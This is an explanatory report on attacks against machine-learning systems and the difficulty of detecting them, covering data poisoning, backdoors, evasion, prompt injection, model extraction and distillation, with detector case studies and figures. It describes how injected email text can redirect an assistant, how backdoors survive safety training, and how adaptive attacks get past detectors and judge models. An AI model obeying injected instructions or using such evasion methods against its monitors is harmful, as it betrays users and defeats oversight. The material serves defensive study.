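# Why attacks on machine-learning systems are hard to detect, and why defences are built service by service

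## Attacks on machine-learning systems and what it means to detect them

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers give a training algorithm many labelled messages instead of writing the filtering rule themselves. The algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its answers mostly match the labels. Software built this way is open to attacks that ordinary programs do not face. An attacker who can influence the training messages can influence the rule, and anyone who can send inputs to the finished model can look for ones it gets wrong.

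Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O’Brien and colleagues, 2019) reported more than 200 papers on such attacks from the previous two years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the literature since 2021 had passed 11,000 papers by July 2024. The 2025 work is a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as a common vocabulary for the field. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they enter and by the attacker's goal: making a system unusable, making it give wrong answers, extracting private information or, with generative models, getting round restrictions on use.

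### Where each attack enters

Suppose a company runs an email service built on one language model. The model sorts spam from legitimate mail, summarises long threads and drafts replies. The company started with a model that another firm had trained on web text, then trained it further on messages that users had marked as spam.

An attack can begin while the company is still collecting data. In a poisoning attack, someone inserts or alters training examples to change what the model learns. Attackers can easily get examples into a spam filter's training data, because anyone can send mail. Vassilev and colleagues recount an early experiment in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages learned to associate the ordinary words with spam and blocked legitimate mail more often. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails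 to Gmail to try to shift its spam classifier. Attackers can also poison text collected from the web. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new content there.

An attacker can poison a model to degrade it generally (availability poisoning, in the taxonomy) or to change its output on a few chosen inputs (targeted poisoning). Targeted poisoning can be harder to detect, because a filter that misjudges mail from only one sender may still have a normal overall error rate, while a filter that has become worse at everything will have a higher one.

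A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might add messages to the training set that contain an odd phrase and are labelled "legitimate". The model learns to associate the phrase with that label, and any spam containing it then gets through. Researchers first demonstrated this on images in 2017, with a small patch as the trigger. This kind of data poisoning requires access to the training data and, later, to the model's inputs. The company may also acquire a backdoor inside the model it took from the other firm. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which such backdoors survived both further training by the new owner and added safety training.

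Once a model is deployed, an attacker can target it without needing the training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Spammers were doing a version of this long before deep learning. In image recognition, the alteration can be too slight for a person to see. An attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals can still find an adversarial example by sending variants of an input and watching the model's answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers often use simpler techniques than the research suggests. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, investigators found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation.

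Prompt injection is specific to language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. An attacker adds text to that stream that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. In direct injection the attacker is the user, while in indirect injection the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. For example, an ordinary-looking email might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the mailbox to an outside address. The person harmed by indirect injection is usually the user, who typed nothing unusual.

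Two other attacks take information from the model without changing its behaviour. In model extraction, a customer queries the model and uses the answers to copy its abilities or parameters. Even an inexact copy can be useful, and attackers can practise evasion on it. Membership inference uses the model's answers to work out whether a given record was in the training data. It works because models tend to fit the examples they trained on more closely than others. One common test counts a record as training data if the model's error on it is below a fixed value. If a model was trained on a study of patients with a rare disease, finding out that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

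### Detection and mitigation

Detection here means using data an operator can observe to decide whether an attack is under way or has happened. A mitigation is a measure that makes an attack fail, makes it harder to carry out or limits the damage. In the email service, a classifier that scores each message for embedded instructions is a detector. A rule that the assistant must get the user's confirmation before forwarding mail is a mitigation, and it works even on malicious messages that nobody has noticed.

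The literature does not always separate detection from mitigation. Vassilev and colleagues discuss detectors under the heading of mitigations, which is reasonable because a detector that deletes suspicious training examples does both jobs. But either can succeed without the other. The forwarding rule stops a theft without recording the attempt. An alert can also come too late to help. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, that when an outside training provider plants a backdoor, the damage is done by the time anyone discovers it, and the customer can then trust neither the model nor the provider's data.

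The evidence an operator can observe depends on the attack. Poisoned examples sit among a very large number of clean ones in the training set, if the company kept it. An injected instruction can be read in a single message. Extraction may show only in the pattern of an account's queries, each of them legitimate on its own. Evasion can leave almost no evidence. Marshall and colleagues point out that an attacker who rehearses offline on a different model may produce no suspicious traffic, so the operator receives only the input that works.

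### How to measure a detector

Most detectors produce a score for each input, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector raises an alert or blocks the input. Take 10,000 messages, 100 of which contain an injected instruction, and invented results for a detector at one threshold:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

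The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless mail, so judging a detector requires both rates.

Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 90 of 288, or about 31%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, is 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 198 + 10), or 0.46. F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test set. With the same true-positive and false-positive rates, this detector would have an F1 of 0.94 on a test set made up half of attacks and half of harmless messages. Published F1 values are therefore hard to compare unless their test sets contain the same share of attacks.

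AUC measures how well a detector separates attacks from harmless messages without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless message, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless messages score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of an attack and a harmless message, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

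A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. If one harmless message in a hundred scores above every attack and the rest score below every attack, the AUC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches an attack also flags that 1% of harmless messages. A service that handles millions of messages a day may not be able to tolerate this, so the true-positive rate at a stated, low false-positive rate is usually more informative for an operator.

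Each of these figures describes a detector's performance on one particular collection of attacks. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The attacker looks for an input that deceives the model and also stays under the detector's threshold. Vassilev and colleagues say any new defence should be tested against adaptive attacks, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that had faced only weak attacks, and stronger ones later broke them. They describe work in which researchers got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. A true-positive rate measured on attacks that ignore the detector is therefore likely to overstate how well it would catch adaptive ones.

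### Microsoft's assessment of 2019

In February 2019, Microsoft announced a research paper on the security of its own AI products, which it said covered problems new to security engineering. One early finding it reported was that machine-learning models are "largely unable to discern between malicious input and benign anomalous data" (Microsoft, 2019). In the email service, for example, a message unlike anything in the training set may be an attack, or it may be from a customer writing in a new language, so being unusual is not enough to identify it as an attack.

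Microsoft applied the point to training data. Attackers do not need to break into a dataset that accepts contributions from anyone. Malicious entries that a system at first treats as low-confidence become trusted over time if they are correctly formatted and there are enough of them. The poisoning can go unnoticed while the model's performance declines for no apparent reason.

The finding concerns models. A separate detector attached to a model might do better, and the company seems to have hoped so. It called for built-in forensic capabilities in AI systems. Together with records of where data came from, these would let engineers establish when a classifier made a decision, which data influenced it and whether that data was trustworthy. The company described this as an early form of "AI intrusion detection".

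The guide by Marshall and colleagues followed in November. They ranked data poisoning as the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, citing the lack of standard detections and mitigations and the dependence on uncurated public datasets. The ranking was a judgement by practitioners, who gave no detection rates or incident counts with it. They wanted reviewers to ask each team, among other things, how it would know if someone had tampered with its data.

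Marshall and colleagues also wanted services to inherit defences from Microsoft's online platforms. They compared this to Visual Studio, Microsoft's development environment, which adds certain security protections to compiled code by default, without programmers having to do anything or even know about them. Their proposal concerned differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one training record can affect the result. They raised it under membership inference, as a matter for future research, and did not extend it to every kind of attack, though that would be a natural step. For most other attacks, they listed published research methods and measures for each team to apply itself, such as rounding the confidence values that a model returns, enforcing a minimum time between calls, or checking the training data daily for unusual shifts.

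Together, the two documents claim that models mostly cannot separate attacks from harmless oddities, that standard detections and mitigations are missing where the threat is greatest, and that platforms should supply defences by default. This assessment dates from 2019, and Microsoft introduced the February paper as "early thinking". The eleven threats in the November guide do not include prompt injection.

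Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that detecting when a model is under attack remains "an ongoing challenge", and called the design of mitigations "ad hoc and fallible". They base the claim about detection on a mathematical result that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to building a classifier that resists them. This is a strong reason for pessimism about evasion, but it does not obviously apply to a poisoned dataset or a customer copying a model.

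The same paper gives a more optimistic view of detecting availability poisoning than Microsoft did. It says operators can usually detect it by monitoring ordinary measures of the model's performance, such as F1 and AUC, because the damage is large. The two views can be reconciled, because an operator who sees F1 fall knows that something is wrong but not what caused it. A legitimate change in the mail people send could produce the same fall. Targeted poisoning need not lower F1 at all. Because detection differs between these cases, the sections below test the 2019 assessment separately for each kind of attack.

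## Detecting hostile inputs

Researchers first tried to build classifiers that labelled adversarial examples correctly. Most of those attempts failed, and some researchers turned to detecting altered inputs and refusing to classify them, which looked easier. Most of this work concerns images, where evasion has been studied most.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a detector that an operator can set up without having seen an attack. They reasoned that an image holds far more detail than a classifier needs, and that an attacker can exploit the surplus. If the operator removes some of that detail, the classifier's answer on an ordinary image should hardly change, but an answer that depends on a subtle alteration probably will change.

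The operator runs the classifier on the image as it arrived and gets a list of probabilities, one for each class. The operator then makes a simplified, or "squeezed", copy and runs the same classifier on that. Xu and colleagues simplified images either by rounding each pixel to fewer possible values, down to pure black and white for handwritten digits, or by smoothing, which replaces a pixel with a value computed from its neighbours or from similar patches elsewhere in the image. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities:

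score = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|

Here p is the list for the original and q is the list for the copy. The score is 0 if the lists are identical, and reaches its maximum of 2 if the classifier is certain of one class for the original and of a different class for the copy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives an ordinary photograph of a cat 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for dog and 0.04 for fox, and gives the squeezed copy 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05. The score is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01, or 0.08. An attacker then alters the photograph so that the classifier gives 0.05 for cat, 0.92 for dog and 0.03 for fox. Squeezing the altered photograph undoes most of the alteration and changes the probabilities to 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05, for a score of 1.56. Any threshold between the two scores separates these images.

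Rounding each pixel to black or white shows why this can work. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.5, a pixel that began below 0.2 or above 0.8 rounds to the same value even after an attacker shifts it by 0.3. Rounding does little against an attacker who changes a few pixels drastically, but smoothing removes many such changes. An operator does not know which attack to expect, so Xu and colleagues applied several simplifications and kept the largest score. With three simplifications, the classifier has to run four times on every image.

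They chose the threshold on harmless images alone, so that no more than 5% of those images exceeded it, and then tested the detector on images it had not met, with eleven attack methods whose users took no account of it:

| Image set | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | Harmless images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
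| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

The threshold for photographs is about 400 times the threshold for digits, so an operator has to set a separate one for each kind of image. Even within ImageNet, a threshold chosen to give 5% false positives on half of the harmless images gave 8.3% on the other half.

The detection rates are also averages that hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every successful example from some of the newest attacks but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest. Xu and colleagues suspected that the older method escaped because it makes larger changes, while their simplifications are better suited to small ones. Cutting the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28% also reduced the share of successful attacks detected to 62%.

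They then tried an adaptive attack that other researchers had written against an earlier version of the detector, but they could run it only on digits. It succeeded on 68% of images when the attacker could change pixels without limit, though many of the altered images looked obviously wrong. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, it succeeded on 1%. Choosing the rounding point at random cut the 68% success rate to 17%. This was encouraging, but it covered only one attack on the easiest of the three image sets. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger settings of existing attack methods readily got past the combined detector, with little visible distortion.

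### The re-evaluations of 2017 and 2020

Feature squeezing was one of many detectors from those years, and its history is typical. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection schemes from seven recent papers in the same way, against attackers with three levels of knowledge. Some attackers were unaware of the detector, some knew its type and how its designers had trained it, and some had the trained detector itself.

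Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. When the attacker knew exactly how they worked, five made the system no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple image sets.

One of the ten detectors was a second neural network trained to separate natural images from adversarial ones. It detected attacks on handwritten digits with 98% accuracy when the attacker did not try to evade it. On colour photographs, for which its designers had made no claims, Carlini and Wagner found that it had to flag 40% of harmless images to catch 70% of attacks. They then searched for digits that would fool both the classifier and the detector. They succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion than an undefended classifier required.

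Each of these detectors relied on some property that seemed to mark adversarial examples as unnatural. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties came from the attack methods then in use. An attacker who knows which property a detector measures can usually find an adversarial example without it. In 2020, Tramèr and others re-evaluated thirteen newer defences and defeated them too, three years after Carlini and Wagner had published recommendations for testing.

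### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt than the long run of failures, which might only mean that nobody has found the right detector yet. Vassilev and colleagues base their pessimism about detecting attacks on this mathematical result.

We can treat a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input, and measure the distance between two images by, for example, the largest change to any pixel. The detector is robust at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. A detector that rejects everything doesn't meet this definition, because it must label x itself correctly.

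Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects. Given an image z, the classifier returns the detector's label for z if the detector accepts it. Otherwise, it searches the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts and returns that image's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to make z. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so if it accepts z, the label is correct. If it rejects z, the search will still find an accepted image within ε/2 of z, because x itself is one. Any image the search finds is at most ε from x, so its label is also correct. The classifier therefore gives z the label of x.

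The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it, so it also rejects some harmless images.

For a deep neural network, finding an accepted image among all those near z is computationally intractable, so the theorem does not provide a robust classifier that anyone could deploy. It also leaves open the logical possibility that some task has a fast robust detector but only slow robust classifiers.

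Tramèr replied that nobody knows how to use unlimited computation to make a classifier robust. The evidence suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of training data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. If someone claims a detector that is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 against changes of 8/255 in any pixel, the claim implies a classifier, however slow, that is 90% robust against changes of 4/255. The best classifier at the time, without extra data, was about 79% robust. Anyone who would doubt a claim of a 90% robust classifier should doubt the detector equally. When Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, though none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. Later re-evaluations broke many of the detectors completely.

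So the theorem is best used to judge whether a claim of robust detection is plausible. It does not prove that robust detection is impossible, and any progress on robust classifiers would also bring progress on detection. It covers only detectors that withstand every alteration within the given distance. A detector that catches 85% of the attackers who don't try to evade it may still be worth running, and the theorem places no limit on that rate.

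The theorem also assumes that the detector judges each input alone. An operator usually has more to go on.

### Watching a caller's queries

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example by querying the model has to send many versions of one image. Each version may look harmless, but ordinary users seldom send thousands of near-copies of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a detector that is "stateful", meaning it keeps a record of earlier queries, and that looks for these near-copies.

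Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists. Comparing pixels directly would miss these similarities, because even a small rotation changes almost every pixel. The detector stores the lists for each account. For each new query, it finds the 50 nearest stored queries and averages their distances from the new one. A small average means the account has been sending many versions of one image. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. After an alert, the service closes the account, and the attacker has to open another.

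In tests, one existing attack needed about 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alerts, while another needed 14,720 and set off 288. Both attacks still found an adversarial example every time, so the benefit of detection is that it makes attacks take more effort. If each account requires a valid credit card or phone number, an attacker who must open hundreds of accounts for one altered image may give up.

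In both tests the detector raised an alert about once every 51 queries. That is close to the fastest rate possible, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts again after each alert. But the recent attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. At the same alert rate, an attacker would need about 20 accounts to make 1,000 queries, which is a much weaker deterrent than needing 288.

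Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by disguising each query, such as by shifting, rotating or brightening the image. The disguised versions of one attack still triggered at least 100 alerts on average. The detector has resisted attacks better than most detectors that examine single images, though later researchers found several weaknesses.

An attacker can spread queries over many accounts from the start, so that no account's history contains enough near-copies to reveal the attack. *Blacklight* (2020) reported that the 2019 detector flagged only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed. Its system, also called Blacklight, reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints and compares them with those of all earlier queries from all accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful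 Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight and similar systems cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

Those attacks had not adapted to the detector. An attacker who can tell when the detector blocks a query can adjust the size and direction of each change until successive queries differ just enough to pass. To catch such queries, the operator has to treat less similar images as suspicious, which flags more harmless users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) traces both problems to comparing a new query with individual earlier ones, since two harmless queries can be very similar by chance. Some services also receive near-copies all day. For example, a security camera that sends a frame to an image classifier every second looks much like an attacker by this measure. The 0.1% false-positive rate from 2019 was measured on a random stream of distinct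 photographs and would not hold for that camera.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use another clue to distinguish an attacker from a camera. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answer, so the model's class probabilities should depend on one another over the course of an attack. Lee and colleagues expect no such dependence in the answers to ordinary camera frames. Their detector first groups similar queries, using a looser standard of similarity than earlier systems could use. It then checks whether the probabilities within each group are correlated over time, and drops the groups in which they are not.

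Lee and colleagues also found a flaw in how earlier systems measure similarity. Comparing two images exactly is slow, so Blacklight uses a fast approximation. The researchers made queries that were close by the exact measure but far apart by the approximate one. Their own approximation includes random choices that the operator keeps secret.

On mixed sequences of harmless and hostile queries, Lee and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 1.00 and a false-positive rate of at most 0.06, compared with 0.97 and 0.42 for other leading systems. They also report that the detector withstood OARS, the best-known adaptive attack on systems of this kind. These results are recent and favourable, but the detector's designers ran the tests themselves. Attackers developed OARS against detectors that rely on similarity, so an attack designed to hide the dependence between successive answers would be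 a harder test. The assumption about cameras also needs checking, because a slow change in light could produce a trend in the probabilities without any attacker. A false-positive rate of 6% would still send an analyst many harmless sequences.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that detectors of this type cannot find an attack prepared offline on a substitute model. They proposed combining their detector with a training method that makes a classifier more resistant to adversarial examples prepared this way.

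### A test on Gmail's malware scanner

Almost all the results so far come from research datasets. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a system in daily use, Gmail's attachment scanning, with the Gmail team's permission. Gmail checks attachments in stages, because running its most thorough scanners on every file would be too slow and expensive. A quick check looks for the signatures of known malware. If it finds none, a router identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents. The researchers attacked the router rather than the specialised scanners.

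Part of the routing depends on a neural network called Magika, which classifies a file from 512 bytes at its beginning, 512 in its middle and 512 at its end. Google had published Magika as open-source software and was using the same parameters in Gmail. The researchers could therefore prepare their attack on their own computers, where no query detector could monitor them. Most file formats contain bytes, such as those in comments, that anyone can change without affecting how the file works. By changing 13 such bytes, the researchers got Magika to misidentify the file type in 90% of cases across seven common formats. When they changed more bytes, they succeeded every time.

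That 90% is the rate for deceiving Magika, not for getting malware through Gmail. The researchers describe only one test of the whole pipeline, a proof of concept in which they emailed a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. They picked a file that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise and had to remove its extension, because Gmail appears to send anything ending in .pdf straight to the PDF scanner. A recipient's computer may be unable to open a file without an extension, though the test file opened normally on one version of the Ubuntu operating system. The demonstration still shows that an error in a component not designed to withstand attack can cancel the protection of the scanners behind it.

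The researchers then tried to repair the router, but most of the standard remedies worked poorly. Retraining the model from a different random starting point, so that the public copy no longer matched the private one, reduced the success of a 10-byte attack from about 90% to 35%. Attackers could recover much of the loss by training several substitute models and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Changing which bytes the model reads worked for a while and then failed in the same way. Training on adversarial examples helped only against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training examples did. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% when the training covered 10-byte changes and to below 90% when it covered 15-byte changes.

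The remedy that worked was to scramble each file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the model, using one round of the AES cipher. Full encryption uses more rounds and would destroy the patterns that the model needs, but one round preserves enough of them. Changing a single byte of the file can alter up to four bytes of the scrambled version, in a way that an attacker without the key cannot easily predict. Attackers who had trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses the repaired model in Gmail.

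Having to change fifty bytes is less of an obstacle than it may sound, because nobody looks at the comment bytes of a PDF, whereas anyone who looks at a photograph can see a large alteration. The researchers estimate that in most common binary formats, an attacker can make room for more than 1,000 changeable bytes within the first 2,048 bytes of a file. They concede that the number of changed bytes does not fully measure an attacker's effort. The protection also fails against someone who obtains the key, and someone with a large budget could still attack by querying Gmail itself.

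The researchers' stated aim was to stop the router from being the weakest part of the pipeline, not to solve the problem of adversarial examples, and by that standard the repair seems to have succeeded. It is a mitigation and gives Gmail no new way to tell that someone is trying to deceive the router. The researchers suspect that scrambling works here because file types differ so much from one another, and they do not know whether it would work for harder tasks.

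### Detecting injected instructions

Prompt injection poses a different problem from an altered photograph. The hostile text is often readable, and a person who saw it would recognise its purpose, but ordinary mail is full of instructions too. "Please forward this to accounts by Friday" is harmless when one colleague writes it to another, but it is an attack if a stranger wrote it for the assistant that reads the mail and the recipient wants nothing forwarded. A detector therefore has to judge whom an instruction is meant for and whether the user would want it carried out, and the wording alone may not be enough to judge either.

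Engineers have three main designs to choose from, and they differ mostly in how much of the situation the detector gets to work with.

The simplest detector is a fine-tuned text classifier. Engineers train a small language model further on examples of injected and harmless text so that it can score how likely a passage is to contain an injection. In the email service, it would score each message before the assistant reads it. Running a small model takes little compute, so the service can check every message. But the classifier usually receives only the passage, without the user's request or any information about what the assistant can do. It is likely to miss attacks that resemble routine business messages, or that use a language or format missing from its training examples. It may also flag harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a newsletter article about prompt injection.

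A probe uses the assistant's own processing. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, known as activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the simplest case it multiplies each of them by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where h stands for the activations, and engineers find the weights w and the constant b from examples of both kinds. The activations reflect the email and the user's request together, so a probe can take account of context that a separate text classifier lacks. It adds almost no computation, because the model has to produce the activations anyway. The main cost is access. A company that rents a model through another firm's interface normally cannot read the activations, and a company that can read them has to fit the probe again whenever the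 model changes.

A probe responds to any internal pattern that went with injections in its training examples. That pattern might reflect a commanding tone or an odd layout instead of an attempt to take control, and engineers cannot easily tell which the probe has learned. If it has learned the tone or layout, an attacker who avoids that feature may go undetected.

The third design uses a second language model as a judge. The service gives it the user's request, the incoming text and perhaps the assistant's proposed action, and the judge checks whether the action serves the request. For example, it can detect that the assistant is about to forward the whole mailbox when the user wanted a summary. The two cheaper designs don't make that comparison directly. But each check requires another run of a capable model, which takes time and money, so an operator might reserve it for risky actions such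 as sending mail or deleting files.

The judge is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so the text can also contain instructions for the judge. If the operator shows the judge only the user's request and the proposed action, the attacker's text no longer reaches it directly, but the judge has less evidence. For example, if the user has asked the assistant to deal with an invoice, a payment to the wrong account may look reasonable.

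An operator can combine the designs by running a classifier that needs little compute on every message and a judge before risky actions. The less the detectors' failures overlap, the stronger the combination, but an attacker will look for inputs on which they all fail. Tramèr's theorem covers classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels and attackers who can move an input only a limited distance, so it does not establish how well such a combination can work. A drafted reply has no single correct label, and a person writing a malicious email can write as much as they like. The reasons to doubt injection detectors come mainly from experiments.

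*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get round a model's restrictions). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. At least six of the twelve defences changed the prompt or the model's training rather than detecting attacks, so the finding is stronger evidence about how researchers test defences than about any one design of detector. Researchers usually test on a fixed set of known attacks, often ones that worked on earlier models, so a high detection rate may show only that the detector recognises old attacks.

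Detectors are harder to test well for language models than for images. With images, automatic methods that needed little computation exposed weak defences more reliably than any human attacker could. The automatic methods for language models are slow, use a lot of computation and need careful tuning, and skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better. A detector may therefore survive an automatic attack only because the attack was weak. To test an injection detector against a determined attacker, an operator currently has to pay people to attack it, tell them how it works, and give them time to adapt.

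## Detecting model copying and leaks of training data

A detector for evasion or prompt injection can look for something in an input that does not belong there, but an attacker extracting a model may send only requests that the service is meant to answer. A customer who asks a language model for 1,000 worked maths solutions might be writing a textbook, testing the model before buying it, or collecting training data for a copy. Companies routinely train one of their own models on another's answers, a technique called distillation. Whether the requests are part of an attack depends on what the customer later does with the answers, on computers the operator cannot see, so the operator has to infer the customer's purpose from the pattern of many queries or from evidence about who is sending them.

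### A statistical test on one caller's queries

*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector of the same name that uses the pattern of queries to an image classifier. It is meant to catch attackers who own few real images and so make artificial ones. They alter earlier images in steps, choosing the steps to show where the model's answer changes.

The distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The designers expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to do the same. An attacker who moves every image by a fixed step produces many distances of almost the same size, which spoils the curve. For each customer, the detector works as follows:

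1. When a new image arrives, the model classifies it. The detector measures the distance from this image to each stored image in the same class and records the smallest distance.
2. If that distance is above a cutoff, the detector stores the new image as well. The cutoff stops near-copies from filling the memory.
3. Once it has more than 100 recorded distances, the detector discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean.
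4. It computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W on the remaining distances and raises an alert if W is below a threshold δ.

The statistic is

W = (a₁x₍₁₎ + a₂x₍₂₎ + … + aₙx₍ₙ₎)² / ((x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²)

where x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎ are the distances in increasing order, x̄ is their mean, and the constants a come from the values one would expect in a normal sample. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances do not fit a bell curve.

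On handwritten digits, with δ set at 0.96, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and raised no false alarms on simulated customers. Both attacks began with about 100 real images, so the alert came soon after the first artificial ones. Judging by the designers' figures, the copy made by the better attack already scored about 83% for agreement with the original by then, compared with 98% after 102,400 queries.

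The threshold for digits did not suit traffic signs. Avoiding all false alarms on signs required lowering δ to 0.87, and at that setting PRADA missed one attack whose larger steps resembled the distances between real images. With δ raised to 0.94, PRADA detected the attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms in a simulation of a car repeatedly photographing the same sign as it approached. Security cameras cause a similar problem for detectors of near-copies.

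An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add useless queries that restore the bell curve. PRADA's designers estimated that this takes at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one. The attacker can instead send only real photographs. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to copying with natural images from unrelated collections.

Attackers can probably evade PRADA most easily by opening more accounts, a weakness the PRADA paper acknowledges. The detector keeps a separate query history for each customer and runs its test only after that history exceeds 100 queries. An attacker could therefore split 1,600 queries evenly among 16 accounts, and PRADA would never test any of them.

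*FlowGuard* (2026), which tests extraction detectors on models that guard energy systems, confirms that PRADA fails when accounts coordinate. A rival detector, FDINet, withstood coordination but had a false-positive rate of 53%. FlowGuard scores each query by how probable it would be among legitimate data, so splitting queries across accounts doesn't help the attacker. But it can only catch queries that look unusual, so a copier can avoid detection by sending ordinary ones.

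An operator could instead pool the histories of all accounts. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that this would create a new leak. If a response depends on what other customers have sent, an attacker can submit a guess at someone else's query and learn from the response whether the guess was right.

### What model providers disclosed in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a later accusation against Alibaba. In September, Anthropic made a larger claim about Alibaba, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), from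 the Hong Kong outlet unwire.hk, describes an allegation that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its chatbot, Kimi.

| Accused | Exchanges claimed | Accounts claimed | Average per account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | about 1,150 | Lawfare |
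| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 | about 43,000 | The Straits Times |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | unwire.hk |

The averages come from simple division. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added together. An account that sends tens of thousands of requests in three months may stand out by volume alone, but one that sends about six a day looks like a person using a chatbot.

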